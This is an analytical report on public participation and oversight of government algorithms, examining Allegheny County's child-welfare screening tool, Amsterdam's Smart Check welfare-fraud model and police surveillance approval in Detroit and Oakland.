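The county commissioned two evaluations from Stanford University and has shared its data with other researchers. The first evaluation compared about 31,000 children reported before the launch with about 34,000 reported afterwards. The overall rate of investigation did not increase, but more of the investigated children turned out to need further help. The gap between the rates of opened cases for Black and white children narrowed, partly because the county opened more cases on white children. Individual screeners did not become measurably more consistent. One measure of accuracy may have fallen slightly, according to Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool* (2019).

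The second evaluation covered October 2019 to March 2021. According to the summary in the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2024), the racial gap shrank by 32 percent for investigations and 92 percent for opened cases, and disappeared for removals. Only the result for opened cases was statistically significant. The pandemic and several policy changes occurred in the same period, so the tool may not have caused all of the reduction.

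The department's 2024 review also relies on a paper that Katherine Rittenhouse wrote with two of the tool's builders. Using reports that the tool does not affect as a comparison group, they estimated that the tool cut the racial gap in investigations of the highest-risk reports from 10.6 to 1.8 percentage points. In a randomised trial of a similar model in Larimer County, Colorado, the racial gap in investigations fell by half. The trial has the strongest design of these studies, though it tested another county's model.

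Critics cite a different number, from a 2022 study by Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues. Pandey and Saxena report that the study found the algorithm alone would have produced a 20 percent gap between Black and white children's screen-in rates, meaning the share of reports the county investigates. Workers reduced the gap to 9 percent by considering the whole situation and allowing for the model's limitations. Pandey and Saxena conclude that the workers, not the score, deserve credit for the smaller gap.

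The 20 and the 9 are correct, but they compare workers who had the tool with the tool acting alone. Rittenhouse and her co-authors compared workers who had the tool with workers who didn't. If both findings are true, workers using the tool treated Black and white families more equally than either workers without it or the tool alone. An agency that read only the favourable evaluations and automated the decision to save money could widen the gap again.

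Screeners do seem to use their own judgment. When a fault caused the tool to display some wrong scores in its first year, their decisions matched the correct scores more closely than the displayed ones. Wildeman (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, analysed transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found that they paid attention only to very high or very low scores. The caseworkers did not oppose such tools on principle, but when they disagreed with a score, they attributed the difference to the algorithm's emphasis on the past and its lack of information about the family's situation, and they rarely changed their minds.

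These studies mostly measure who gets investigated and what the county does next. In 2024 the department still listed the tool's effect on child safety among its planned evaluations.

### Why families should be included

Some parents eventually gave their opinions to academics. In 2022 Logan Stapleton and colleagues published a study of seven discussion groups with 35 people, including parents, lawyers and social workers. Most opposed predictive models in child welfare, which they saw as a form of surveillance that reinforced racism. They wanted affected families to have more influence on decisions about them. Some said the money would do more good if the county gave it to families.

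The department replied that these concerns "did not appear justified" and pointed out that the participants had not seen the evidence on racial gaps. That is a fair answer to the charge of racism, but it does not address the remark about money, which is an objection to the premise. Taken literally, the remark is weak, because development and evaluation cost about $1.2 million, or roughly $100 for each discretionary report in 2017. But it can also be read as a claim that the agency should work on relieving poverty before it improves how it identifies families at risk, and evidence of the tool's accuracy could not refute that claim.

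The case for including families has two parts. First, parents know things that officials may not, such as why a family missed appointments or what an unfounded investigation does to a household. Officials could learn these things through good interviews. Second, parents live under the county's power, and an investigation can end with the loss of a child. Giving families a share in deciding whom to suspect is one way for the county to earn its right to that power, and interviews would not be a substitute.

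Advice to include affected people is now common. In *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development*, Kallina, Bohné and Singh (2025) analysed 56 guidance documents from 29 organisations, including UN bodies, governments and campaign groups, and found five benefits that these organisations expect from participation. They then surveyed 130 people who work on AI, interviewed ten of them, and estimated how much current commercial practice contributes to each benefit.

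| Expected benefit | Organisations that expect it (of 29) | Estimated contribution of current practice |
|---|---|---|
| Rebalancing decision power | 26 | Very low |
| Understanding the setting where people will use the system | 26 | Medium, within a limited scope |
| Anticipating risks | 22 | Medium, within a limited scope |
| Public understanding and trust | 16 | Very low |
| Public scrutiny and monitoring | 15 | Low, within a limited scope |

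The scope of involvement is limited because companies mainly talk to people who matter to their revenue. In the survey, 58 percent of respondents had involved typical users. Although 32 percent said their system affected people who don't use it, only 11 percent had involved such people. When asked why they involved stakeholders, 58 percent chose understanding their needs and 11 percent chose giving agency to those affected. None of the ten interviewees had worked out a system's goal with its users or the people it affected. Nearly all had received the goal from their own managers or a client's, and most brought in outsiders only once they had something to show them. One interviewee had found serious risks to a vulnerable group and said management cared only about the bad press.

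Kallina and colleagues recruited through social media and a survey platform with a call that mentioned stakeholder involvement, so their respondents were probably more interested in the subject than most developers. Ordinary practice may be worse than they reported. The figures describe companies and can't show how often public agencies do better. Allegheny County did more than most of the interviewees' employers, since it held open meetings and published its evaluations, but its leaders also chose the goal themselves.

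### Being consulted and having a say

An organisation that consults people listens to them but can still do what it likes. People have *decision power* if the organisation needs their agreement to go ahead or must adopt what they decide. As long as everybody likes the plan, nobody can tell whether people have decision power or are only being consulted.

Several groups in Allegheny County had some influence. Foundations could have declined to pay. Supervisors can overrule the tool on any report. The department had deliberately left the current allegation out of the first version, but it "yielded" when call screeners asked for the second to take account of it, because this would give them more confidence in the score. In its accounts, the county does not credit any parent with a change of this kind. Hornby Zeller Associates describe the community meetings as a way to inform people about the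 county's decision to use predictive modelling. Parents who came could ask about privacy and get an answer, but could not reopen the decision to predict removals.

Professionals represented families instead. A service provider may know hundreds of parents and speak up for them sincerely, but it may also depend on the county for contracts, and it will never be the subject of a child-welfare investigation. Like using spending to measure illness, this substitution works when the two go together, but it fails people whose interests differ from those of their representatives. A standing council of people affected by the decisions, like the council of benefit recipients that Amsterdam consulted about its fraud model, avoids that particular problem even if it can only advise.

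Deciding who should have decision power would be harder in child welfare. Parents under suspicion have a reason to want fewer investigations, including ones that would protect their children. A veto for parents might also have blocked a tool that, on the evidence so far, narrowed the racial gap. Children are decision subjects too, and the youngest cannot speak for themselves, so somebody has to speak for them. Organisations like KidsVoice can do part of that. Adults who went through the system as children could do it from experience, and some would remember investigations that came too late as well as ones that should never have happened.

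## Welfare-fraud detection in Amsterdam: the people affected objected

Smart Check was an AI system for choosing which applications for social assistance in Amsterdam to investigate. In March 2022 the Participation Council, a committee of up to 15 benefit recipients, advocates and other representatives, told the city to abandon it. The council had a formal role in advising on welfare. The city changed the model and continued the project. After a pilot in 2023, the city could not rule out that the model discriminated, and it ended the project that November.

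Three news organisations, MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper Trouw, investigated what had happened. The city gave them several versions of the model. Privacy law barred it from handing over applicants' data, so it ran the journalists' tests on that data itself. The Pulitzer Center carries their joint article, *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

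### What the city wanted from the model

Until 2007, Amsterdam sent someone to the home of every welfare applicant. Since then, a caseworker has read each application and passed suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank records, summon the applicant and sometimes visit unannounced. An investigation can delay money the applicant needs. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong, according to figures from Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser to the city and former fraud investigator.

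The city began designing Smart Check in 2019 to take over the caseworker's first screening. Officials hoped to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of those cases. In one internal document, the city predicted savings of €2.4 million a year and up to 125 fewer people facing debt collection. Anyone who receives too much assistance has to pay back the excess, and Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) describes the aim as keeping vulnerable people out of debt rather than catching as many fraudsters as possible.

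Dutch officials had good reason to be careful. The national government had used an algorithm to look for fraud in childcare benefits and wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. The cabinet resigned over the scandal in 2021. Amsterdam had also used a "Fraud Scorecard" that counted education, neighbourhood, parenthood and gender as risk factors.

Smart Check used 15 characteristics of each applicant, including past benefits, total assets and the number of addresses on file. The developers left out gender and nationality, and tried to avoid stand-ins for them such as postal codes. They chose an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that adds up a separate contribution from each input, so staff could see what raised an applicant's score. A score above 0.56 marked the application as "investigation-worthy".

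That phrase was also the target variable. The model learned it from about 3,400 past investigations, and the city admitted that its staff had used subjective judgement to label them, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. The label did not distinguish people who cheated from people who misread the form. Weerts (2026) argues in *Algoritmes en Discriminatie*, a study for the Dutch human rights institute, that this distinction matters for equality law. People whose first language isn't Dutch may make more honest mistakes, so a model with a loose definition of fraud can disadvantage them without using their nationality.

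The 3,400 cases also came only from people the city had already chosen to investigate. Weerts explains that nobody can use such data to reliably estimate how often a model wrongly flags people, or misses people it should flag, without further assumptions. The usual remedy is to check a random sample of applicants. But some of the 14 data professionals she interviewed found that hard to justify, partly because inspectors see little point in visiting people who have almost certainly done nothing wrong.

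### Choosing a definition of fairness

The city tested its model for bias, which the journalists found that Rotterdam and the French social security agency had never done. It first had to decide what would count as bias. Lighthouse Reports calculated four common measures for the first version of the model:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the group that the model flags | 34.6% | 53.0% |
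| Share of the group that the model wrongly flags | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share wrongly flagged among people who need no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of the model's flags that are wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse by three of the four measures. Dutch applicants fared worse by the last one, because flags on them were more often mistaken. Officials chose to compare the share of all applicants in each group whom the model wrongly flagged, because they wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. They rejected the last measure because they thought it put too much weight on the model's efficiency.

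The city chose its measure for a humane reason, but the measure understated the problem for the people the city was worried about. It showed a gap of about 30 percent between non-Dutch and Dutch applicants. Among applicants who needed no investigation, non-Dutch applicants were 70 percent more likely to be flagged than Dutch ones. The figures differ because the city's measure also counts people who did need investigating, and a larger share of non-Dutch applicants were labelled that way in the data. If past investigators had been too suspicious of foreigners, the measure would have hidden some of the harm.

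The City of Amsterdam's *Fairness handbook*, a guide for its developers, warns that small, often implicit decisions during development affect how much harm a model does. This decision was explicit and the city gave its reasons, but officials made it on behalf of applicants. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green member of the elected city council, later listed "What is bias?" among the political questions that the city had never settled as a matter of policy.

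The city's data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consultancy Deloitte all approved the project. The city also consulted the Civic AI Lab at the University of Amsterdam, whose scientific director, Sennay Ghebreab, warns that models trained on past investigations pick up past biases.

### The Participation Council's advice

City staff presented Smart Check to the Participation Council in late 2021. Anke van der Vliet, a member who had campaigned for women on welfare since the 1970s, says the council distrusted it from the start. "We wanted to know, is it to my advantage or disadvantage?" she told the journalists. Two more meetings did not change the members' minds. In March 2022 they wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and that the city should discontinue it. They called the algorithm "disproportionate" because only around 3 percent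 of applications were fraudulent.

The council also objected to using year of birth as a sign of risk, which it considered discriminatory, and to the city's use of algorithms on citizens' data without transparency or democratic control. In response to the complaint about age, the developers removed age and other variables. They also took more care to show that they were using personal data responsibly. The city was willing to change the design, but it did not follow the council's advice to stop, which was an objection to the project's premise.

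openresearch.amsterdam's *Slimme Check* (2024), an account on the city's research website, credits the council with "valuable input on the design and use of this algorithm". That is an odd description of advice not to use it. Pandey and Saxena's theory that agencies record the kinds of public input that leave their power alone fits this sentence well. It fits the rest of the account less well, because openresearch.amsterdam also states plainly that the council wanted the city to stop, and lists its reasons.

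Paul de Koning, a consultant who managed the pilot, doubts that the council would ever have supported Smart Check. He says there was "too much emotion in that group" about the benefits system and that members feared another scandal. He may be right that no version would have satisfied them, but their objection is no less reasonable for that. Henk Kroon, who helps claimants at the Amsterdam Welfare Association, had the more practical fear that officials would hide behind the system and that its errors would be harder to correct than a caseworker's.

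A veto for benefit recipients would raise the same problem as one for parents in Allegheny County. An elected city council can weigh recipients' interests against those of taxpayers. But Amsterdam's council members learned about Smart Check only in March 2023, just as the pilot was due to begin. IJmker says it was clear that officials were informing the council rather than asking it to vote. The city went ahead against the advice of the people affected and without a vote by their elected representatives. Its best defence is that caseworkers already had the authority to screen applications, and that the alderman in charge, the politician who runs the department, answers to the council. Council members did question him afterwards, but by then the city had chosen the target and the fairness measure and had scored real applicants.

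The Participation Council no longer exists. In December 2023, weeks after the alderman cancelled Smart Check, the city's executive proposed abolishing the council, and the elected council repealed the ordinance behind it, as Gemeente Amsterdam's *Intrekking van de Verordening Participatieraad Amsterdam* (2024) records. Rules published by Gemeente Amsterdam (2025) for an Advisory Council exclude anyone whose membership of the old council has ended. The timing is not evidence that Smart Check was a reason for the abolition, but a council is in a weak position to oppose a city that can abolish it.

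### What the 3 percent figure shows

The Participation Council counted fraud, while the city looked for errors of any kind. This difference greatly affects how accurate the same model appears.

Every number in this example is invented except the 3 percent fraud rate. Of 1,000 applications, 30 are fraudulent, 70 contain an honest mistake large enough to change the payment, and the other 900 are correct. A model flags 80 percent of the 100 applications with fraud or a mistake, and 10 percent of the correct ones.

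| Type of application | Number | Flagged by the model |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 30 | 24 |
| Honest mistake | 70 | 56 |
| Correct | 900 | 90 |
| Total | 1,000 | 170 |

Of the 170 flagged applicants, 24 have cheated, so 86 percent of the flags are wrong if the purpose is to find fraud. If the purpose is to find errors, 80 flags are right and 53 percent are wrong. The model classifies most applications correctly, but so many applications are correct that wrongly flagging even a small share of them produces many false positives.

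Someone who made an honest mistake might be glad that the city caught it before it led to debt. But Smart Check sent that person to the same enforcement department as a suspected cheat. If the aim was to spare people debt, help with the form might have worked better. A city spokesperson told the journalists that Amsterdam had tried for years to avoid punishing mistakes but that the national welfare system "obliges municipalities to punish".

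A model can be useful even when fraud is rare. With a stricter threshold, the invented model might flag half of the applications with something wrong and only 2 percent of the correct ones. It would flag 68 people, of whom 15 had cheated, 35 had made a mistake and 18 had done nothing wrong. The city would miss the other half of the applications with something wrong, but it would needlessly investigate far fewer people.

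Caseworkers also have to find a few bad applications among many good ones. Amsterdam's caseworkers flagged around 7 percent of people, or 70 in every 1,000. If 38 of those 70 investigations found nothing, which is consistent with Bodaar's "more than half", the caseworkers would be right about as often as the invented model with its looser threshold. But they would needlessly investigate 38 people, compared with 90 for the model. The city therefore had to compare how many people each method flagged, as well as how often each was right, to know whether Smart Check was an improvement.

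The council's word "disproportionate" also raises a problem that no threshold can fix, because the city profiles all 1,000 people, including 970 who have not cheated, to find 30 cheats. *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment* (2025) reports that a Dutch court considered a similar intrusion in February 2020. The court ruled that the law behind SyRI, a system for detecting welfare fraud, did not strike a fair balance between finding fraud and protecting privacy. That ruling concerned a different system and does not settle whether Smart Check was lawful. Smart Check took its data from the population register and the city's own benefit files, so the city was mainly using information it already held for a new purpose.

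On proportionality, the city answered that a better model would mean fewer needless investigations. It made this argument in *Researchworthiness*, its entry in the Algorithm Register, a public list of government algorithms. The argument was reasonable as long as the model worked as the city expected.

### From the first test to the pilot

In May 2022 the city's analysts tested the model on about a year of recent applications. Investigators re-examined the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was 30 percent more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than Dutch citizens, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. It also wrongly flagged men more often than women.

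The analysts ran the same test on the caseworkers, which agencies rarely do. Caseworkers more often wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals.

To correct the model, the developers changed how much each past investigation counted in training. Suppose the records contain 100 Western applicants, of whom 40 were investigation-worthy, and 100 non-Western applicants, of whom 60 were. A model trained on these records will associate signs of a non-Western background with being investigation-worthy. The developers can count each of the 40 Western cases as 1.25 and each of the 60 non-Western cases as 0.83, so that each group adds up to about 50. They can then count each of the remaining 60 Western applicants as 0.83 and each of the remaining 40 non-Western applicants as 1.25, so that these groups also add up to about 50. In the reweighted data, nationality no longer predicts who is investigation-worthy.

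The numbers in that example are invented, but the city used this method. In its internal tests, the reweighted model wrongly flagged Western and non-Western applicants at almost the same rate and was 20 percent more accurate than caseworkers. But the developers had corrected only for nationality. The first model was more likely to wrongly flag full-time parents than other people, and reweighting widened that gap. The city did not notice because it had not checked whether applicants had children.

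Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who had informally advised the city on its AI systems for nearly two years, saw the plan in February 2023. He warned officials in a letter that correcting the average for migrants could leave the model unfair to migrant women, or to migrant women in particular postal codes, and that such biases would be hard to detect. The journalists' later finding about parents supports his warning.

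The pilot took place in mid-2023, though accounts differ on the exact months. The model scored nearly 1,600 real applications, and this time a flag could lead to an investigation with consequences. An enforcement employee first checked whether each flagged application was worth pursuing. Lighthouse Reports found that bias had returned in the opposite direction, with the model now 22 percent more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than others.

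### Two accounts of how well it worked

The city and the journalists disagree about how well the model worked. According to openresearch.amsterdam, the final evaluation found that Smart Check "appeared to perform better than the old method", with fewer false positives, while the bias analysis was inconclusive. The journalists report that the model flagged more applications than caseworkers had, and that its flags were barely more likely to be correct. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* calls the model "both biased and ineffective".

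The city and the journalists may disagree partly because they measured false positives differently. One of the pilot's goals was to reduce the proportion of false positives. If a model flags many more people and is right slightly more often, the proportion of wrong flags falls while the number of people wrongly flagged rises. The city's summary says that the number fell, which is hard to reconcile with the journalists' findings, but both accounts could be correct if the summary meant the proportion.

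The two sides may also have lacked a proper comparison between the model and caseworkers. The Pulitzer Center article says that a person reviewed each application alongside the model. But the technical analysis says that the model completely replaced the caseworkers' screening, so the city could no longer compare the two side by side. If the technical analysis is right, Smart Check can only be compared with caseworkers' work from an earlier period, when the applicants may have been different.

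The city's final evaluation, which officials presented to a council committee in early 2024, should settle the matter, but the online summary gives its conclusions without the figures behind them. The journalists' account deserves more weight because they published their data and code, which makes it easier to check. Their account is still limited, because the city ran the tests for them and could not fully reproduce some of its own earlier results.

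Lighthouse Reports convincingly attributes the extra flags to the training data. More than half of the cases in it were investigation-worthy, because they came from people the city already suspected, while the share among ordinary applicants was far lower. A model trained on such cases will flag too many applicants, and the threshold of 0.56, which the developers could have raised, was too low to correct for that. The council had pointed out that fraud was rare without making this technical argument, but that rarity helps explain what went wrong.

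Nobody has explained the reversal of the bias so well, but chance may have played a part. Suppose that half of the 1,600 applicants were women, and that the model wrongly flagged 80 men and 98 women. Women would then have been wrongly flagged 22 percent more often than men, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 15 percent of the time. The real counts may have been larger or smaller. Weerts warns that small datasets often make comparisons between groups unreliable, which may be why the city used the word "inconclusive".

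### The decision to stop

De Koning and others on the team wanted to keep testing, perhaps for another year. De Zwart recommended stopping. In early November 2023 he told the city that the algorithm carried an unavoidable risk of automating unequal treatment, and that nobody had shown it to be useful enough to justify that risk. Later that month Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, ended the project. He afterwards told the city council that he would have found a biased algorithm very hard to justify. Two parties asked for a technical session on the evaluation, and in April 2024 the council members agreed with his decision.

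The city estimates that it spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte, but the true figure is uncertain because existing staff did much of the work. IJmker recalls a colleague suggesting that the city could have hired people to stay in personal contact with those it was trying to reach. As in Allegheny County, the remark was partly about money and partly about whether the city had chosen the right problem.

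openresearch.amsterdam presents the outcome as a success for participation, because the politicians' concerns matched those of the Participation Council. They did match, but the alderman acted 20 months after the council's advice and for a narrower reason. He stopped because the city could not be certain that the model was free of discrimination. If it had passed the bias test, the city might well have adopted it, and the council's view that such a system should not exist would have counted for nothing.

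### Whether the city was right to go back to caseworkers

De Zwart thinks the pilot failed because its aim was wrong. The city had followed all the usual advice on responsible AI and still built something that was "fundamentally a bad idea". He doubts that a government may use people's past behaviour to judge future behaviour that nobody can predict, and he thinks the city should instead have looked for people who don't claim the benefits they are entitled to.

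His argument about prediction does not quite fit Smart Check, which estimated whether a submitted application contained an error, something an investigator could check. But the model still used a person's earlier benefits and addresses as grounds for suspicion, and people who frequently move house have done nothing to deserve that. Van der Vliet and other advocates also thought the city was working on the wrong problem. They wanted it to address benefits that lag behind the cost of living, the duty to document every change in one's life, and officials' distrust of claimants.

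Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check and has since left the city, is uneasy about the decision to drop the model because the city went back to caseworkers whose screening its own analysis had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. He calls this "a bit like no decision", although it was a decision to keep the old bias. Jiahao Chen, an AI ethics consultant, asks why people hold AI systems to a higher standard than human staff, when nobody had systematically tried to correct the caseworkers' bias.

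Their general point is sound. Dare and Gambrill defended the Allegheny tool with a similar comparison, and a city that judges only the model will always find a reason to keep the caseworkers. Groot Wassink required certainty that the system does not discriminate, a condition no caseworker could meet either. In Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination*, Weerts says that completely preventing discrimination in algorithms is almost impossible. Human selection can be much worse than anything Amsterdam measured. According to research Weerts cites, Dutch officials checking student grants picked students with a non-European migration background for home visits six times as often as other students.

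However, the comparison supports Smart Check less strongly than Berkers suggests. In the pilot, the model was biased against women and Dutch nationals, as the caseworkers had been. If the journalists are right, it also sent more people to investigators. On that evidence, keeping the model would have continued the bias against the same groups and exposed more people to it. A version with a higher threshold might have done better, but the city stopped without testing one.

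Van der Vliet opposed the model, but when the journalists asked her about discrimination in the existing system, she said her group had always complained about that too. The city could have dropped the model and still used what it had learned about its caseworkers, for example by having a second person check a sample of their decisions. It had that information only because of Smart Check, since it tested the caseworkers just to have something to compare the model with. The city promised a report on human bias in the welfare process, but by June 2025 it had postponed publication several times.

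The same disagreement continues at national level. In June 2026 Amnesty International called for a ban on risk-profiling algorithms in government and asked agencies to stop using them immediately (van Trigt 2026, *Amnesty International*). Weerts finds the question of a ban difficult and suggests that governments might do better to prevent fraud in the first place. In October 2026 journalists revealed that the fraud unit of the national benefits agency UWV fined people with non-Dutch surnames more often and more harshly than others. The agency's board had had an internal analysis of this gap since December (Gore-Langton 2026, *Minister seeks inquiry into benefit fines for non-Dutch surnames*). Banning algorithms will not close the gap if it comes from how staff decide on fines.

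## Police surveillance in Detroit and Oakland: approval by an outside body

Amsterdam's Participation Council could tell the city to abandon Smart Check but could not make the city comply. Some American cities have passed laws that require elected approval and public notice before the police can acquire surveillance technology. Pandey and Saxena count 25 jurisdictions with some version of such a law by 2021. Detroit passed its law almost four years after buying facial-recognition software. Oakland passed one in 2018 and has since banned facial recognition. In both cities, people outside the police department have tried to stop systems that the police wanted but have seldom succeeded.

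### How Detroit bought facial recognition

Project Green Light, which began in 2016, lets Detroit's police monitor cameras at businesses that pay to take part. Biometric Update's *Detroit officials deny police use real-time facial recognition with city surveillance network* reports that the network has more than 500 cameras.

Facial-recognition software compares a face in an image with a database of photographs and lists possible matches. In January 2017, the company DataWorks Plus responded to Detroit's invitation to bid with a proposal entitled *Facial Recognition & Real Time Video Feed Facial Recognition* (2017). The city had asked for both capabilities, so officials had decided what the system should do six months before the city council voted on it.

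Detroit's city council approved the contract on 25 July 2017, according to the Detroit Financial Review Commission's *City Resolution 2017-18* (2017). Pandey and Saxena write that the city signed it without public input or council approval, but they are wrong about the council. The commission, a state body that oversaw the city's finances, approved the contract six days after the council did. The $1,048,444 contract was one of 38 on a list, and its entry included the phrase "performs image searches" but did not mention live video.

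No contract on that list could take effect without the commission's approval. Two bodies outside the police could have stopped the purchase, so a law requiring only a council vote would have changed nothing in 2017. Pandey and Saxena are probably right about public input. The World Socialist Web Site (2021), a partisan outlet, also says that the city installed the system without public review. According to MuckRock, the city released the contract only in May 2019, after a public-records request.

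The police did not send a proposed policy for the software to the Board of Police Commissioners, which reviews police policy, until January 2019. They withdrew it in June and returned in August with a version that no longer allowed live video. Hicks and White (2019), in *Policy Division Memorandum on Policy Recommendations for Facial Recognition*, then proposed more than 20 changes on behalf of the board's staff. By that time, the police had been using the software for almost two years. Hicks and White recommended that detectives use it only for violent crimes and serious home invasions, and that a match never be sufficient grounds for an arrest. They also wanted bans on live video and on use for immigration enforcement, and an annual public report from the police covering lawsuits, costs and whether the software was useful.

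### The 2020 vote

The contract expired in July 2020. The police wanted about $220,000 for two more years of upgrades and maintenance, but the council postponed its vote to allow more discussion with residents. By then the software had contributed to at least two wrongful arrests, including that of Robert Williams, whom the police accused of stealing watches from a shop. FOX 2 Detroit's *Detroit council approves contract to continue use of facial recognition software* reports that officers had shown a security guard Williams's driver's-licence photo.

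At the council's September meeting, 32 people spoke and an overwhelming majority opposed the contract, according to WWJ's *Detroit council OKs contract for controversial facial recognition software*. One of them, Tawana Petty, had campaigned against the system for years. She said that Detroit was using racially biased technology against Black residents while "predominately white cities" were banning it. A more accurate algorithm would address only part of her objection, because she also objected to which people American cities choose to watch.

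Michigan Public's *Detroit City Council passes police facial recognition contract* (2020) reports the case for the contract. Councilmember James Tate said that many victims of crime did not feel safe and wanted "any and all tools" that might bring justice. The police said they now had strict rules against misidentification, and that their own software searched only mug shots from past arrests. Investigators could also send a lead to the state police, who had access to about 45 million images, including driver's licences. The Detroit police had used facial recognition 106 times that year, and it had helped with 12 arrests. Those figures don't show how many of the 12 people were guilty, or whether detectives would have found them anyway.

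The council approved the contract by six votes to three. Counting speakers understates the weight Tate's argument deserves, because people who attend a hearing are not a representative sample of the city, and victims of crime have interests of their own. An elected majority heard the objections and disagreed, which is how democratic authorisation is supposed to work.

Two days before the vote, Ikonomova (2020) reported in *Detroit will continue to use facial recognition regardless of council vote* that city and police officials believed they could keep using the software whatever the council decided, because they had bought it outright. A "no" vote would have ended upgrades and support, so the software might have become less useful over the years. The council could have stopped the system in 2017 by refusing to buy it, but by 2020 it would probably have had to pass a ban.

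### Detroit's ordinance in practice

In 2021 Detroit adopted the Community Input Over Government Surveillance ordinance. It requires the police to get the city council's approval, after a public hearing, before they deploy new surveillance technology. According to the Detroit Metro Times, they must also publish a detailed report at least 14 days before the council's discussion. The World Socialist Web Site complained that the ordinance did nothing about the facial recognition the city already had.

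Pandey and Saxena concentrate on the exception for "exigent circumstances", meaning emergencies. By their account, the police may continue or expand surveillance in an emergency without the usual approval, the police decide what counts as an emergency, and the council approves extensions in closed session. Petty called this "a predictable slippery slope". Some exception is reasonable, because detectives should not have to wait 14 days during a kidnapping, but it is a weakness that the police define an exception they themselves want to use.

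The ordinance came before the courts over a different system, ShotSpotter, which uses sensors to detect gunfire and sends the location to the police. In 2022 residents and legal groups sued over two multi-million-dollar contracts, saying that the city had not published its report in time. The city replied that they had no standing to sue, because their interest was the same as every other citizen's. If the courts had accepted that argument, hardly anyone could have enforced a law meant to protect the whole public.

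The trial court rejected the argument about standing but dismissed the case. In October 2025, three years into the dispute, a divided Michigan Court of Appeals (2025) reversed part of that decision and held that Detroit had not met the ordinance's notice requirements. The police still had the sensors after the ruling. According to BridgeDetroit (2025), the judges did not cancel the contracts and left the lower court to decide the consequences.

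The council voted on ShotSpotter again on 30 June 2026 and narrowly approved a nine-month extension, after some members questioned the system's effectiveness and cost (Osborne and Herak, 2026, *Detroit City Council renews ShotSpotter after emotional testimony, heated council debate*). The police will invite other companies to compete, according to The Detroit News' *Detroit police will request bids to replace ShotSpotter tech*. The extension runs to March 2027, so the council should soon have another chance to refuse. A refusal might also have more effect than in 2020, when the police expected to carry on even if the council refused. Lewis (2026), in *City council approves extending ShotSpotter contract in Detroit through March 2027*, describes the 2026 vote as keeping the system running.

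### How a proposal moves through Oakland's process

Oakland's Privacy Advisory Commission grew out of a campaign against the Domain Awareness Center, a surveillance project at the city's port. The city council created it in January 2016 with nine members, whom the mayor appoints and the council approves. The commission then spent 18 months drafting a surveillance law, which the council passed unanimously in May 2018, according to the City of Oakland's *PAC Surveillance Technology Ordinance* (2018).

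The Oakland City Council's *Ordinance Amending Oakland Municipal Code Chapter 9.64* (2021) sets out the current process. Suppose that the police want a new kind of street camera:

1. Before they apply for a grant or invite bids, they notify the commission's chair, who puts the plan on the next agenda. The commission can support it, object or suggest changes.
2. The police write an impact report and a use policy. The report covers costs, risks to civil liberties, and other cities' experience. It must also list the alternatives they considered, including ones that need no new technology, and explain why each is inadequate. The policy says who may use the cameras, for what purpose, and how long the police keep the data.
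3. The commission has 90 days to recommend that the council adopt, change or reject the policy.
4. The council holds a public hearing. It must consider the commission's advice, and it can approve the cameras only if it finds that the benefits to the community outweigh the costs, that the plan protects civil rights, and that no cheaper or less intrusive alternative would work as well.
5. Every year the police report what they collected, whom they shared it with, what it cost, and whether it worked. After hearing from the commission, the council weighs the benefits and costs again. If it withdraws its earlier finding, the police must stop using the cameras.

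In the second and fourth steps, the police must defend their framing of the problem by explaining why they need cameras rather than, for instance, better street lighting. Neither Allegheny County's families nor Amsterdam's benefit recipients could force officials to answer this kind of question. The first step requires that discussion to happen before the police invite bids. In Detroit, the invitation to bid had already asked for live facial recognition.

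There are several ways around this process. If the commission makes no recommendation within 90 days, the proposal goes to the council without one. This prevents the commission from blocking a proposal by delaying, but it also makes a commission with vacant seats easy to bypass. Two of the nine seats were vacant in September 2025, according to the Oakland Privacy Advisory Commission's *Regular Meeting Agenda* (2025). Technology that the city used before the law existed can stay in use until the council votes on it.

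Oakland also has an exception for emergencies, with tighter limits than those Pandey and Saxena describe in Detroit. The police must believe in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury, or that evidence about such a danger is about to disappear. They may use the technology only for that emergency and must report its use to the commission afterwards. They must return any equipment within seven days unless the council approves it or grants more time. A similar exception covers events that attract at least 10,000 people and could draw national media attention.

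The police can also avoid the approval requirement by relying on other agencies. The council has to approve any written agreement to share surveillance technology, but the ordinance doesn't stop the police from receiving evidence that someone else's cameras produced during a criminal investigation.

The police can also fail to hand over information. In 2021 the privacy group Secure Justice went to court, arguing that the police and the City Attorney's Office had broken the ordinance by withholding documents the commission had requested. Pandey and Saxena describe this as the commission chair's own lawsuit. They add that the commission's nine volunteers had no full-time staff to get information from city departments. The commission can't advise the council about documents it never receives, and the council could then meet its duty to "consider" the commission's advice even when that advice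 is based on incomplete information.

### What Oakland's commission has stopped, and what it has not

The commission's greatest success was helping to ban technologies in advance. The Oakland Privacy Advisory Commission's *May 2 Meeting Packet* (2019) lists a proposal from two commissioners to ban the city from using facial recognition, and the council adopted the ban that year. In 2020 commissioners proposed extending it to other ways of identifying people from their bodies or behaviour, and to software that predicts where crime will happen or who will commit it. The 2021 amendments added both to the ban. Oakland's police therefore cannot buy facial recognition, as Detroit's police did in 2017, even with the commission's approval, unless the council changes the law.

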